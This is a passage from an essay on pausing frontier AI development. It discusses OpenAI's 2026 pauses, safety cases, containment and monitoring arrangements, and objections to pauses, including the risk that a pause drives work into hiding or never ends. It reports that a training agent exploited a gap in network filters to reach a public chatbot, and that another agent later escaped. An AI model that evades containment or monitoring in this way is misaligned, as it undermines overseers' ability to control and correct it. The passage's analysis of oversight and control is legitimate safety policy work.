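In August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, slowed the development of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. This requirement partly addresses Häggström's point that testing can itself be dangerous.

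The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

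OpenAI explained the decision by referring to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the incident exposed a gap in the network controls, the argument no longer supported continuing. Nobody had to show that a catastrophe was likely, which is how a burden-of-proof rule should work.

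Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues for learning from those industries and works through a basic safety argument about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and AI that conceals its real goals. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

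The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the arrangements that followed. The most advanced training runs have no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually try to break the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

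Expected value could easily justify a pause this short. If it delayed life-saving treatments by the full 11 days, and those treatments would have prevented every ordinary death, about 1.9 million more people would die. Even then, the pause would on average save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 4,000.

However, OpenAI still judges its own compliance. Its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar commitments by other developers to halt if worrying capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready. If a company decides for itself which safeguards are suitable, it can meet its burden of proof without convincing anyone else.

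On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal resembles Steel's idea of adjusting the precaution to the threat. But OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so nobody can yet tell how much restraint the proposal would require.

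### Objections to pauses

A pause may drive AI development into hiding. Aguirre replies that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could track the chips and cap the amount of computation used for training and running AI. Manufacturers could build some of these controls into the chips, like the security features in phones. These measures would make it difficult to run a secret project on today's scale, but they would work less well if algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a project under a fixed cap could do what would once have taken eight times the cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a new algorithm than a data centre.

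Development may also move to someone less careful. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5% risk and its rival's 15%. If whoever finishes first prevents the other from launching, and the careful company is ahead, pausing could triple the risk. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and this is one way that could happen. But the example assumes that the winner stops the loser. If both companies would launch anyway and the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 19%, and a pause by the careful company lowers it to 15%.

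Displacement is a much stronger objection to one company's pause than to an international one. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and uses this to argue for shared rules. People who doubt that such rules are possible often point to China. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American ones to destroy the world. That is surely true, but they may believe that the danger is small or that the Americans will cheat. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their treaty for this reason, and admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

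Finally, a temporary pause may never end. An end condition helps, but the length of the pause then depends on how strict the condition is and how quickly research progresses. The table shows how long it would take to reduce a 20% risk to each of two possible limits.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 years | 527 years |
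| 10% | 28 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |

If research is slow enough, a conditional pause will outlast everyone now alive. Bostrom's timing model avoids this by ending the pause when the benefit of further research no longer outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime. But using the model requires the same estimates that many people adopted a precautionary rule to avoid making.

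Governments could instead make a pause expire after, say, three years unless they renewed it. An expiry date prevents a pause from continuing through neglect, and regular renewal gives voters a chance to reconsider. But it also shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the pause, because they must win a vote before it expires. If AI companies had grown richer and voters more impatient by then, the pause could end while the danger was as great as before.

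A pause can also end too early because the people running it overestimate what they have fixed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, and that another of its agents escaped within weeks. An independent inspector might also have missed the gap in the filters, but would have had no competitive reason to hurry.
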